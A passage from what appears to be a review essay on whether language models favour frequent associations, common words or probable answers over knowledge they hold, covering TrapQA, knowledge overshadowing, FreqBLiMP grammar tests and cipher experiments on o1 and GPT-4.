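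Taken literally, the assumption also implies that a model would give the same answer if the errand were to buy a gift card at the car wash. Hu and colleagues don't claim this. They adopted the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable and expect it to fail when the two keys often appear together in a model's training data. In an appendix, they let the prompt raise or lower the weight of each combination by up to a factor of *B*. The shortcut is then sure to win only if its prior advantage is greater than *B*². An advantage of 12 is enough if *B* is 3 (*B*² = 9), but not if *B* is 4 (*B*² = 16). So we can't use the theorem to predict whether models will make these errors until someone measures how much a prompt changes these weights.

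In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for the car wash in seven open models. They recorded the log odds of "walk" against "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the need for the car determined the answer, a model would prefer driving to the car wash just as strongly at every distance.

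None of the models showed such a flat preference. The car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 in log odds, which multiplies the odds of driving by between about 7 and 24,000. Six models still preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So the prompt does shift the preference towards driving, contrary to the simple version of the theorem, but often not far enough. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, though how strongly still depended on the distance. It was right mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

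This looks much like a prior and evidence adding together, as in McCoy and colleagues' analysis, but it doesn't show that the prior comes from frequency. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the same mistake to salience, since the question mentions the distance but not the need for the car. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting how often training text links short distances with walking.

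### Choosing between two scientists

Hu and colleagues built a test called TrapQA to look for these errors and ran it with web search and other tools turned off. One part has 2,925 questions about scientists. The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and picked out pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people except for a final fact that ruled out one of them. One description is of a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

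In separate conversations, the researchers asked two yes-or-no probe questions about the decisive fact, in this case whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. If the model has both facts, it has enough information to choose Witten.

The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of a model's errors that it made despite answering both probes correctly.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Error rate, both probes right | Error rate, other questions | Share of errors with both probes right |
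|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90 | 18.99 | 39.74 | 60.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22 | 2.62 | 28.86 | 36.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23 | 34.46 | 41.30 | 55.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56 | 6.04 | 27.89 | 45.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50 | 2.01 | 19.05 | 78.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15 | 2.59 | 27.27 | 80.43 |
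| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76 | 7.91 | 34.52 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26 | 6.25 | 37.20 | 53.00 |

In six of the eight settings, models had answered both probes correctly for more than half of the questions they got wrong. They got both probes wrong for at most 5.5% of those questions. This appears to be strong evidence that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it.

The last column needs care, though, because it depends on how much a model knows. Gemini answered both probes correctly on about 97% of the questions, so most of its errors were likely to be on those questions. Knowledge made a large difference to error rates. With high thinking, Claude was wrong on 2.6% of the questions where it had both probes right and 28.9% of the others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's error rates may also be low partly because it wrote the questions.

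A bigger problem is that a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, and so is right as often as wrong. GPT-5.2 with high thinking missed one probe on 362 questions and both on 17, which implies about 345 more questions where it got both right by guessing at least one. If it chose the wrong scientist on those questions as often as it did on questions where it missed a probe, lucky guesses would account for about 128 of its 159 errors with both probes right. For Gemini with low thinking, they would account for only 16 of 57 such errors.

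Assuming pure guessing gives a worst case, because some wrong probe answers must reflect firm false beliefs. For Claude with high thinking, the calculation predicts more errors of this kind than occurred. Still, the share of errors that models made despite knowing the facts could be well below the figures in the last column.

### What changes when the facts are in the prompt

Hu and colleagues also ran the questions with both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. Six of the eight settings then had no errors, and the worst, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, had an error rate of 3.38%. The models could therefore compare two facts when both were in the prompt, but had trouble retrieving the facts from memory while also making a choice.

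This is hard to explain with the simple version of the theorem, because the counts in the training text are the same whether or not the prompt includes profiles. It fits better with McCoy and colleagues' view that the prior matters less when the evidence is clear. It also fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often store a fact but can recall it only in some contexts.

Models were wrong less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the rest, and the difference had the same direction in all eight settings. Hu and colleagues measured fame by page views, page length and external links. This result is another difficulty because the prior depends partly on how often a key occurs, so models might be expected to favour the more famous scientist.

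They conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as a university or an award. That may be right, but they did not measure those links in the training text. A simpler explanation, from the learning account, is that models know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. Those facts mattered. GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose wrongly 46% of the time when it missed only the probe about the wrong candidate, compared with 32% when it missed only the probe about the right one. The gap was in the same direction in all eight settings.

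### Everyday choices

The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions like the one about the car wash. Hu and colleagues drew tempting shortcuts from a database of words that people associate with each other. GPT wrote short scenarios in which the tempting option breaks a practical requirement, and Claude checked them. In one scenario, maintenance staff need to read a mower's serial plate and try a new key in its fuel cap. The model must decide whether to drive the mower over or walk there without it.

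| Model | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 182 | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |

At least one of the four models missed 211 of the questions. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, since the prompt gives the relevant details and the rest is common sense, but this part of the test has no separate probes to confirm this. The link to frequency is also indirect, because the shortcuts come from associations that people report, which may not match what is common in the training text.

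A correct answer to such a question is also hard to interpret. A model that always chose to bring the mower would be right here without understanding the requirement. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differ by a few words, so that a constraint applies in only one of them. For instance, one pair changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry.

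All ten models tested applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. They applied absent constraints in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question right when the constraint applied, but acted as if it applied in 18% of the trials where it didn't. A preference for the cautious option can therefore make a model look better on questions like TrapQA's than it is. A strong pull towards the obvious shortcut also can't fully explain the models' errors.

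### Removing and strengthening an association

Several of the same researchers then tried to change the associations directly. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, revised the theory so that the wording of the question can shift the balance between keys. Their formula multiplies the ratio of the priors by a measure of how strongly the question is associated with each key:

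$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid z,x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid z,x)}\propto\frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)}\times\frac{P(x\mid k_r)}{P(x\mid k_w)}$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* is the rest of the prompt, and *r* and *w* mark the keys for the right and wrong answers. The formula still assumes that the rest of the prompt makes no difference.

One experiment used 91 scientist questions that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had got wrong. Each question contained one phrase that favoured the right answer and another that favoured the wrong one. The researchers neutralised phrases by replacing the model's internal representations of them with an average one, then had the model answer ten times.

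| Phrase neutralised | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong answer | 52.4% |
| The one favouring the right answer | 15.4% |

Neutralising random phrases of the same lengths gave 38.0% and 32.5% respectively. The rise to 52.4% doesn't prove the model had the knowledge, because a coin toss would do about as well. The fall to 15.4% is stronger evidence, because the model must have been making some use of the correct association even on questions it usually got wrong. The researchers chose these questions for their strong opposing phrases, so the experiment doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

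Tong and colleagues also sorted the model's errors by apparent cause. On the full set of scientist questions, they attributed 43% of errors to missing knowledge and 35% to distraction by a competing association. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, they attributed 85% to missing or wrong knowledge and only 11% to distraction. The sorting rules differ between tests, so the figures are rough, but whether knowledge is missing or unused clearly depends on the questions. TrapQA's designers looked for questions where associations would mislead.

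Another experiment tested whether frequency causes the preference. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, further on 40 sentences about each person. Every person was linked to two institutions. One link appeared in two sentences and the other in 2 to 28, with the pattern reversed for the other person in the pair. The test prompts included both biographies and mentioned an institution that the two people shared, so the institution didn't help the models choose between them.

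As the imbalance grew, the models more strongly favoured the person who had appeared more often with that institution in training. The measure of this preference, based on the average log probability per token, rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3. It trended upward in all nine training runs.

This is the best evidence so far that frequency can make a model favour one answer over another when the prompt gives no reason to. But the effect was slight in one of the three models. The researchers also changed only the last layers of pretrained models, and they measured preferences, not errors.

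### When a popular fact displaces a rarer one

Errors of this kind can arise even if every statement in the training data is true. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a popular fact displaces a rare one that shares most of its wording. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

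To control the frequencies, they trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, which imitated pairs such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", where one word decides how the phrase should end. The popular version was between 2 and 100 times as common as the rare one. The relative hallucination rate is how often a model gives the popular answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gives that answer to the popular prompt. A model that outputs "Year" after 90% of popular prompts and 45% of rare ones has a rate of 0.5.

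This rate, *R*, rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio *P*:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Going from a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 10 therefore adds as much to the rate as going from 10 to 50. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since a model can't give the popular answer more than 100% of the time. The researchers found laws of the same form for model size and for the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinguishing part. Laws fitted to the random tokens predicted the rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%.

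The experiment doesn't show whether these models knew the rare facts, because it has no separate probe for that knowledge. The facts were all in the training data, but a model that never learned to tell "Groundhog" from "New" would make the same mistakes, and the learning account would explain them well.

Better evidence comes from a remedy called CoDA, which compares a model's predictions with and without the neglected word, then favours answers that depend on that word. Without further training, CoDA raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on the random-token statements from 20.8% to 46.8%, so the model must have stored more about the rare facts than its ordinary answers showed.

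The evidence from natural training text is thinner. Zhang and colleagues list five prompts that OLMo answered incorrectly, with counts from its public training text. One prompt asked for outstanding female AI scientists, and OLMo's answer included two men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones, so the error could be due to overshadowing or to missing knowledge.

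### Whether larger models are worse

Zhang and colleagues also report that common facts overshadow rare ones more in larger models, which they attribute to those models compressing information more efficiently. The earlier *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same trend in fine-tuned models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. This trend seems to contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, whose larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not.

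Both findings could be true, because the studies used different kinds of rare material. Huang and colleagues' invented tasks had no popular counterparts with almost the same wording, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately created such counterparts. A larger model might have more room for unrelated rare tasks and still be more likely to extend a popular pattern where it doesn't apply.

But the evidence that size does harm is weaker. Huang and colleagues varied size within one model family and used ordinary pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues compared models from several families on only 11,800 random-token statements. Their fine-tuning experiments used a batch size of 16 for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and 1 for larger models. That difference could explain some of the apparent effect of size in those experiments.

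Size may also change the mix of errors without making models worse. Suppose a small model makes 60 errors from missing knowledge and 20 from unused knowledge, while a larger one makes 10 and 15. The larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but unused knowledge now accounts for 60% of its errors instead of 25%. This would fit the results for Gemma 3, where recall failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models, but not Zhang and colleagues' stronger claim that the error rate itself rises with size.

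### Experiments that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine Tong and colleagues' invented people with Huang and colleagues' method of inserting material during pretraining. Researchers would add invented facts to the training text of an open model family, choosing how often each association appeared, and train models of several sizes. They would ask for each fact directly, in several wordings and without answer options, to make lucky guesses unlikely. *ShadowBench* (2026) uses a related control for commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It replaces a person's name in a question with "the subject" and treats the score with the name restored as the most the model could be expected to achieve.

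The comparison questions would also have to be equally difficult. Each would need two versions of the same length and form, one where the common association favors the right answer and one where it favors the wrong answer. If the learning account is correct, a model that reliably recalls the facts should do about equally well on both versions, however much the frequencies differ. If common associations override facts the model has learned, it should do worse when they favor the wrong answer, and the gap should widen as the frequencies become more unequal.

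An easier test would be to ask OLMo, whose training text is public, TrapQA's scientist questions. Researchers could count how often each scientist appears in that text with the attributes in the description, then check whether the wrong candidate has the higher count on the questions OLMo gets wrong. If those counts predicted errors no better than fame did, the claim that frequency causes the errors would lose much of its support.

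## Does knowledge of grammar hold up when the words are rare?

Much of grammar doesn't depend on knowing particular words. If "gorp" is a singular noun, "the gorp adds nothing" is grammatical and "the gorp add nothing" is not, whatever "gorp" means. A model that has learned this rule should apply it to rare words as well as to common ones. If it relies on familiar wording instead, it should do worse as the words get rarer.

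### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, which makes one of them ungrammatical. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), has become the standard English collection. One example is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The test doesn't involve asking the model about grammar, so it also works on models without post-training.

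BLiMP covers 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each, and majority votes of human judges agreed with 96.4% of its answers. GPT-2, the best model in the original tests, scored 89.0% on subject–verb agreement, close to individual people's 90.9%. On argument structure, which includes whether a verb can take an object, GPT-2 scored 78.3% and individual people scored 90.0%.

BLiMP builds its sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for little variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues argue that an odd sentence such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" is equally odd in its grammatical and ungrammatical versions, so the oddness shouldn't affect which one a model chooses. But most of the words are common, so BLiMP scores are weak evidence of how well models apply grammar to rare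 ones.

### Why a low probability is not a grammatical failure

Rare words make a sentence less probable even when its grammar is perfect. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why this need not matter in a minimal pair. They treat a sentence's probability as the product of how likely anyone is to express that message and how likely they are to word it that way. Suppose a message has probability $P(m)$, speakers make an error with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and there are $K$ possible errors. Then

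$$P(\text{right})\approx P(m)(1-\varepsilon),\qquad P(\text{wrong})\approx P(m)(1-\varepsilon)\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Dividing the probability of the right sentence by that of the wrong one cancels the probability of the message and leaves $K/\varepsilon$. With an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 1% and $K = 10$ possible errors, the right sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the wrong one, whether the message has a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion.

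Tests on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese supported this. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and models chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. But when the researchers mixed all the English sentences together, probability did a poor job of separating the grammatical ones from the rest, with an AUC of at most 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5). A sentence's probability is therefore useful for judging its grammar mainly when compared with its partner's.

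The cancellation fails if the two sentences don't express equally likely messages. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but "he" is far more common than "Cordelia", so a model that has learned the rule might still give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

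### Early evidence of fragility

In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) measured how much imbalances in word frequency affect BLiMP scores. One pair contrasts "Grace's piano teachers are known" with "Grace's piano teachers are replied". The natural log of the word's frequency in the models' training text is 8.35 for "known" and 6.20 for "replied", so the correct word is about 8.6 times as common.

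The researchers ranked all the pairs by this difference. They defined frequency bias as accuracy on the top third, where the right sentence has the more common wording, minus accuracy on the bottom third. Three standard types of model had biases of up to 13.7 percentage points after training on about 10 million words, and the researchers' own small model had a bias of 9.8 points.

They blamed the training objective, because each update normally rewards only the word that occurred. Their remedy, syntactic smoothing, shares part of each update with words that play similar grammatical roles. Before training, they count how often each token occurs as a noun, a verb or one of ten other parts of speech, and compare these profiles. If the next word is "walked", it might get half of the reward, while tokens with similar profiles get most of the other half. Each time the model is trained on a common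 verb, it therefore also learns something about where a rare verb such as "obnebulate" can appear.

The table compares this method with ordinary label smoothing, which shares the reward equally among all tokens and uses no grammatical information.

| Training method | Share of reward spread | Frequency bias | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 9.8 | 71.4 |
| Label smoothing | 20% | 5.5 | 73.2 |
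| Label smoothing | 50% | 2.7 | 73.0 |
| Syntactic smoothing | 20% | 2.9 | 73.2 |
| Syntactic smoothing | 50% | −0.2 | 72.1 |

Label smoothing alone removed over 70% of the bias, so most of the improvement didn't require grammatical information. Accuracy rose much less than the bias fell. Assuming accuracy on the middle third stayed the same, the strongest syntactic smoothing raised accuracy on the bottom third by about 6 points and lowered it on the top third by about 4. Syntactic smoothing seems to have reduced the model's preference for common words more than it taught the model grammar.

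These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model had eight layers and Llama 3 learned from over a million times as much text. They show that a small model with little training can have a large frequency bias, but a larger model might not have one.

### The same contrasts with rarer words

FreqBLiMP, which White and Arase released in September 2026, tests much larger models. It recreates all 67 types of contrast with common words (3.5 to 5.5 on the Zipf scale), rare words (2.4 to 3.2) and very rare words (1.2 to 2.2). Each point on the scale is a factor of ten in frequency. Each range has 67,000 pairs. Only the nouns, verbs and adjectives change.

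White and Arase scored the models in three ways:

- Sentence likelihood compares the probabilities of the two sentences, as BLiMP does.
- Template likelihood does the same after adding a statement that the sentence is grammatically acceptable.
- Yes/No scoring asks whether each sentence is acceptable and compares how strongly the model favours "Yes".

Sentence likelihood fell steadily as words became rarer in all seven models without post-training. Log probability fell by an average of 2.58 per word from the most common words to the rarest, which in natural logarithms makes each word about 13 times less probable. Accuracy changed far less. The table shows the percentage accuracy when scored by sentence likelihood, along with the change from common to very rare words. The last column shows the same change under Yes/No scoring.

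| Model | Common | Rare | Very rare | Change | Yes/No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | −1.9 | −7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 | −2.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.7 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 77.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3 | 76.9 | 75.7 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

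Rare words lower accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points when measured by sentence likelihood, and by an average of 0.8 points by template likelihood. Yes/No scoring shows larger losses for most models, though the figure for Gemma 4 E4B means little because that model was close to guessing. Sentence likelihood can also understate the loss when accuracy starts low. On whether a verb can go without its object, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% by sentence likelihood, but from 87.0% to 72.6% by Yes/No scoring.

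Very rare words break into more tokens, which raised the average sentence from 9.7 tokens to 14.0, but token count doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Among pairs of matching length, about a third of the total, the average drop was 2.4 points instead of 1.5. The effect is still small. Rewriting BLiMP with similarly common words lowered accuracy by a median of 1.6 points, and then replacing those with very rare words lowered it by about the same amount again.

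The models can't have been relying mainly on familiar word combinations either. White and Arase searched a large collection of American English for combinations of closely linked words, such as a verb and its object. The collection lacked 17.7% of the combinations made of common words and 86.3% of those made of very rare words. A model that chose sentences by recognising such combinations should have lost far more than a few points.

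### Rules for any word and facts about one word

The small average loss conceals large losses on some contrasts and gains on others. These are Yes/No accuracies, in percent, averaged over six models without Gemma 4 E4B:

| Contrast | Common | Very rare | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb argument structure, all types | 87.3 | 77.3 | −10.0 |
| Which verbs can be passive, one type | 91.4 | 76.2 | −15.1 |
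| Gender of "himself" and similar words | 97.9 | 89.4 | −8.5 |
| Agreement of "this" or "these" with a noun | 92.8 | 93.1 | +0.4 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 92.0 | 94.4 | +2.4 |

Choosing "Splicers weren't readjusted" over "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that people can readjust something but can't flounce it, since both verbs end in "-ed". Similarly, "Every opa isn't slicing himself" is better than the version with "itself" only because an opa is a grandfather. But anyone who knows how English agreement works can choose "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes" over the version with "chafe" without knowing what a masker is.

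Agreement is a rule that applies to any word whose form shows whether it is singular or plural. But whether a verb takes an object varies by verb, so a model has to learn it from text that contains the verb. The losses are mostly in this knowledge of individual words, as the learning account would predict. White and Arase also list animacy (whether a noun denotes a living thing) as a weak point, but the evidence is mixed. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points on one test of animate subjects and rose by 3.0 on another.

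Rare words sometimes even improve accuracy. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the wrong verb "have" would sound natural right after "sergeants". "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals" has the same structure but no familiar phrase that favors the wrong verb. On contrasts like this, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 87.3% with rare words.

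*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James et al., 2025) found a similar division using word counts from the models' own training text. It tested 16 small models, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Some sentence pairs tested meaning by swapping nouns or verbs, as in "The boat is sleeping on the mat", and others tested agreement, as in "The strategists analyzes". Between the most common words and the rarest, accuracy on meaning fell by 32 points in the models trained on 10 million words and by 29 points in those trained on 100 million. Accuracy on agreement fell by 13 and 8 points respectively, even though the rarest agreement cases included word forms that never occurred in training.

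Missing knowledge of the words was part of the problem. When the researchers put a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence, accuracy on the meaning of the rarest words rose by about 5 points.

People also have trouble when a contrast depends on an unfamiliar word. White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs. On eight contrasts where models had got worse, the speakers were undecided in 15.6% of cases with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones. In more than half of the undecided cases, they didn't know some of the words. When they did choose a sentence, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones. On three contrasts where models had been stable, their accuracy stayed at about 98%.

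Some of the models' drop in accuracy also reflects unclear questions. On the eight declining contrasts, Yes/No accuracy fell by 6.7 points across all the pairs that people judged, but by 4.2 points on the pairs where at least two of the three speakers chose the intended answer.

### Why larger models were not more robust

Larger models were not consistently better with rare words. The larger Llama lost less accuracy than the smaller one when scored by sentence likelihood, but the larger Gemma and Qwen lost more than their smaller versions. The larger Llama lost more and the larger Qwen lost less when scored by Yes/No answers. These results fit poorly with Huang and colleagues' claim that larger models keep more of what they learn about rare material.

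The words may not have been rare enough to test that claim, though. A Zipf frequency of 1.2 means about 16 occurrences per billion words, or 16,000 in a trillion, so both sizes of model may have had plenty of chances to learn them. The remaining difficulty might lie in knowledge that few of those occurrences reveal, such as whether a verb can be used in the passive.

### What would settle the disagreement

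FreqBLiMP shows that word frequency can strongly affect a sentence's probability without determining which of two sentences a model prefers. This counts against the broad claim that models fall back on word frequency whenever words are unfamiliar. It doesn't refute the Edinburgh group's narrower finding, because that finding depends on a difference in frequency between premise and conclusion, and FreqBLiMP makes both sentences in a pair rarer together.

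Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, found that a noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in how well three models handled its grammar, even though the most common nouns were over 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The noun is the same in both sentences of a pair such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk", so its frequency favours neither.

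In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's choice between singular and plural verbs depends on how common each form is. They had BERT, an early Google language model, choose between the two forms in nonsense sentences. BERT chose the wrong form 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

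They then retrained BERT with controlled verb counts. When they kept the right form's count fixed and added examples of the wrong form, BERT made more errors, so the imbalance itself was a cause. But a separate classifier could predict from BERT's internal state whether the right form was singular or plural, no less accurately than before. BERT therefore had the information it needed about the verb's number, though they couldn't tell from the experiment whether the common form overrode the agreement rule or BERT had failed to learn the rule.

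One FreqBLiMP result hints that familiar wording can still override grammar in newer models. The test pairs sentences such as "All girls are tedious to treasure" with ungrammatical ones built around the familiar phrase "supposed to". The seven models rated the grammatical sentence as more likely only 46.8% of the time with common words and 22.4% with very rare ones. This is a poor test of rarity because White and Arase had too few suitable adjectives to make the key words rare, but the 22.4% score still shows that the models usually rated the ungrammatical sentence as more likely.

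A test that could decide between the smoothing paper and FreqBLiMP would vary the frequency of the right and wrong words separately, in the same models. For passive verbs, it might use pairs like these:

| Right verb | Wrong verb | Right sentence | Wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | The guests were invited | The guests were smiled |
| Rare | Rare | The guests were regaled | The guests were loitered |
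| Common | Rare | The guests were invited | The guests were loitered |
| Rare | Common | The guests were regaled | The guests were smiled |

FreqBLiMP mainly compares the top two rows, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues' measure compares the bottom two. If large models still have the bias found in 2024, they should do much better when only the right verb is common than when only the wrong one is. If the bias came from too little training, accuracy in those two rows should be about equal. The test would need sentences with the same number of tokens and a separate question to check that the model knows "regale" takes an object. Agreement should be tested separately, because a preference for common forms there would mean that frequency can override a general rule as well as fill gaps in what a model knows about particular verbs.

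## Do reasoning training and preference training remove the bias?

McCoy and colleagues first tested models trained mainly to predict text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This might weaken frequency bias, because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on how probable it is as text. McCoy and colleagues' analysis also implies that working in steps should help.

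OpenAI's o1 was an early model of this kind. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) evaluated a preview version on several of the tests previously used on GPT-4.

### The tests on o1

o1 correctly decoded 92% of the cipher messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable ones. GPT-4 had scored 51% and 13%. The gap was therefore slightly wider in o1, at 45 points instead of 38, though GPT-4 had less room to fall.

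Whole-sentence scores understate the progress. If we assume ten-word sentences and independent errors, o1 got under 1% of the words wrong in probable sentences and about 7% in improbable ones, so it handled improbable sentences about as well as GPT-4 had handled probable ones. It also did better on probable answers than on improbable ones when reversing words, decoding Pig Latin and moving articles.

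Task frequency seemed to matter much less. In each of five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common task as on the rare one. It correctly formed acronyms from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But some of o1's scores were close to 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder.

In the original sorting task, a model could usually order the words by their first letters. In the harder version, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. On this version, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The researchers also tested ciphers with the common shift of 13 and the rare shift of 12. o1 did about equally well on both shifts when the messages were probable, but better on the shift of 13 with improbable ones.

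OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it contained. o1 used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. It also used more for the rare cipher, and more for improbable answers on all four tasks that varied the answer's probability. For the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, the token counts hardly differed. Where they did differ, the extra reasoning seems to have made up for the task's rarity, so a test that records only accuracy would miss the bias.

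### Where the bias can enter a chain of reasoning

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model could still favour probable answers because it writes its reasoning as text, and anything that generates text by statistical prediction tends towards probable text. They also suggest that the model may consider several candidate answers and prefer one because it looks more plausible.

There is good evidence for the first in a model without reasoning training. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time and then write the whole word. Every word had seven letters and two tokens. The probable ones were real words such as "mariner", and the improbable ones were strings such as "xcbrouw". Because GPT-4 wrote down each letter, the researchers could compare the letters with the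 final answer. These are percentages of 100 words in each row, added up from their counts:

| Cipher and type of word | All letters right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, probable | 26 | 53 |
| Shift of 4, improbable | 21 | 8 |
| Shift of 13, probable | 16 | 70 |
| Shift of 13, improbable | 16 | 26 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded all the letters correctly equally often for probable and improbable words, but its final answers were right for 70% of the probable words and 26% of the improbable ones. The whole difference arose when it combined the letters into a word. If the decoded letters are S, T, A, Z, a model that favours probable text may write "stay", which corrects a decoding mistake if the message was "stay" but introduces an error if it was "staz". With a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded all the letters of 21 improbable words correctly, then wrote 14 of those words wrongly.

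The model makes these errors even though it can do the shifting. When Prabhakar and colleagues turned the letters into numbers and asked for the same operation, GPT-4 was almost always right. When they told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk instead, it did about as badly as with no reasoning at all. The steps therefore have to be written down to be useful, even though a model can depart from them when it writes the answer.

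Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar lapse in GPT-4o. They asked it to write a table showing which letter stands for which, then encode or decode a text. Every valid table it produced was correct, but with a shift of six it got only 10% of the ordinary English texts right. With a shift of three and freedom to reason as it liked, it decoded all the ordinary texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. Musawi and Lu think it had memorised the coded forms of common words. That could explain some of the gap between ordinary and nonsense texts, as could a preference for probable answers or the extra tokens in nonsense words.

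The second route, choosing between candidates, is still a conjecture. A model that had correctly decoded "a bridge of their owl" might reject it as nonsense and try again, because wrongly decoded messages tend to be gibberish and rejecting nonsense is usually a good check. This would also fit o1's longer reasoning on improbable answers. Researchers could test the conjecture by checking whether an open reasoning model writes down correct answers and then abandons them.

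### Reasoning models since o1

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published the output-probability tests on a reasoning model newer than o1. Reasoning models have improved greatly since the o1 preview, so its scores of 47% and 92% are not estimates of how current models would score. In TrapQA, more thinking sharply reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors but not Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which were already rare.

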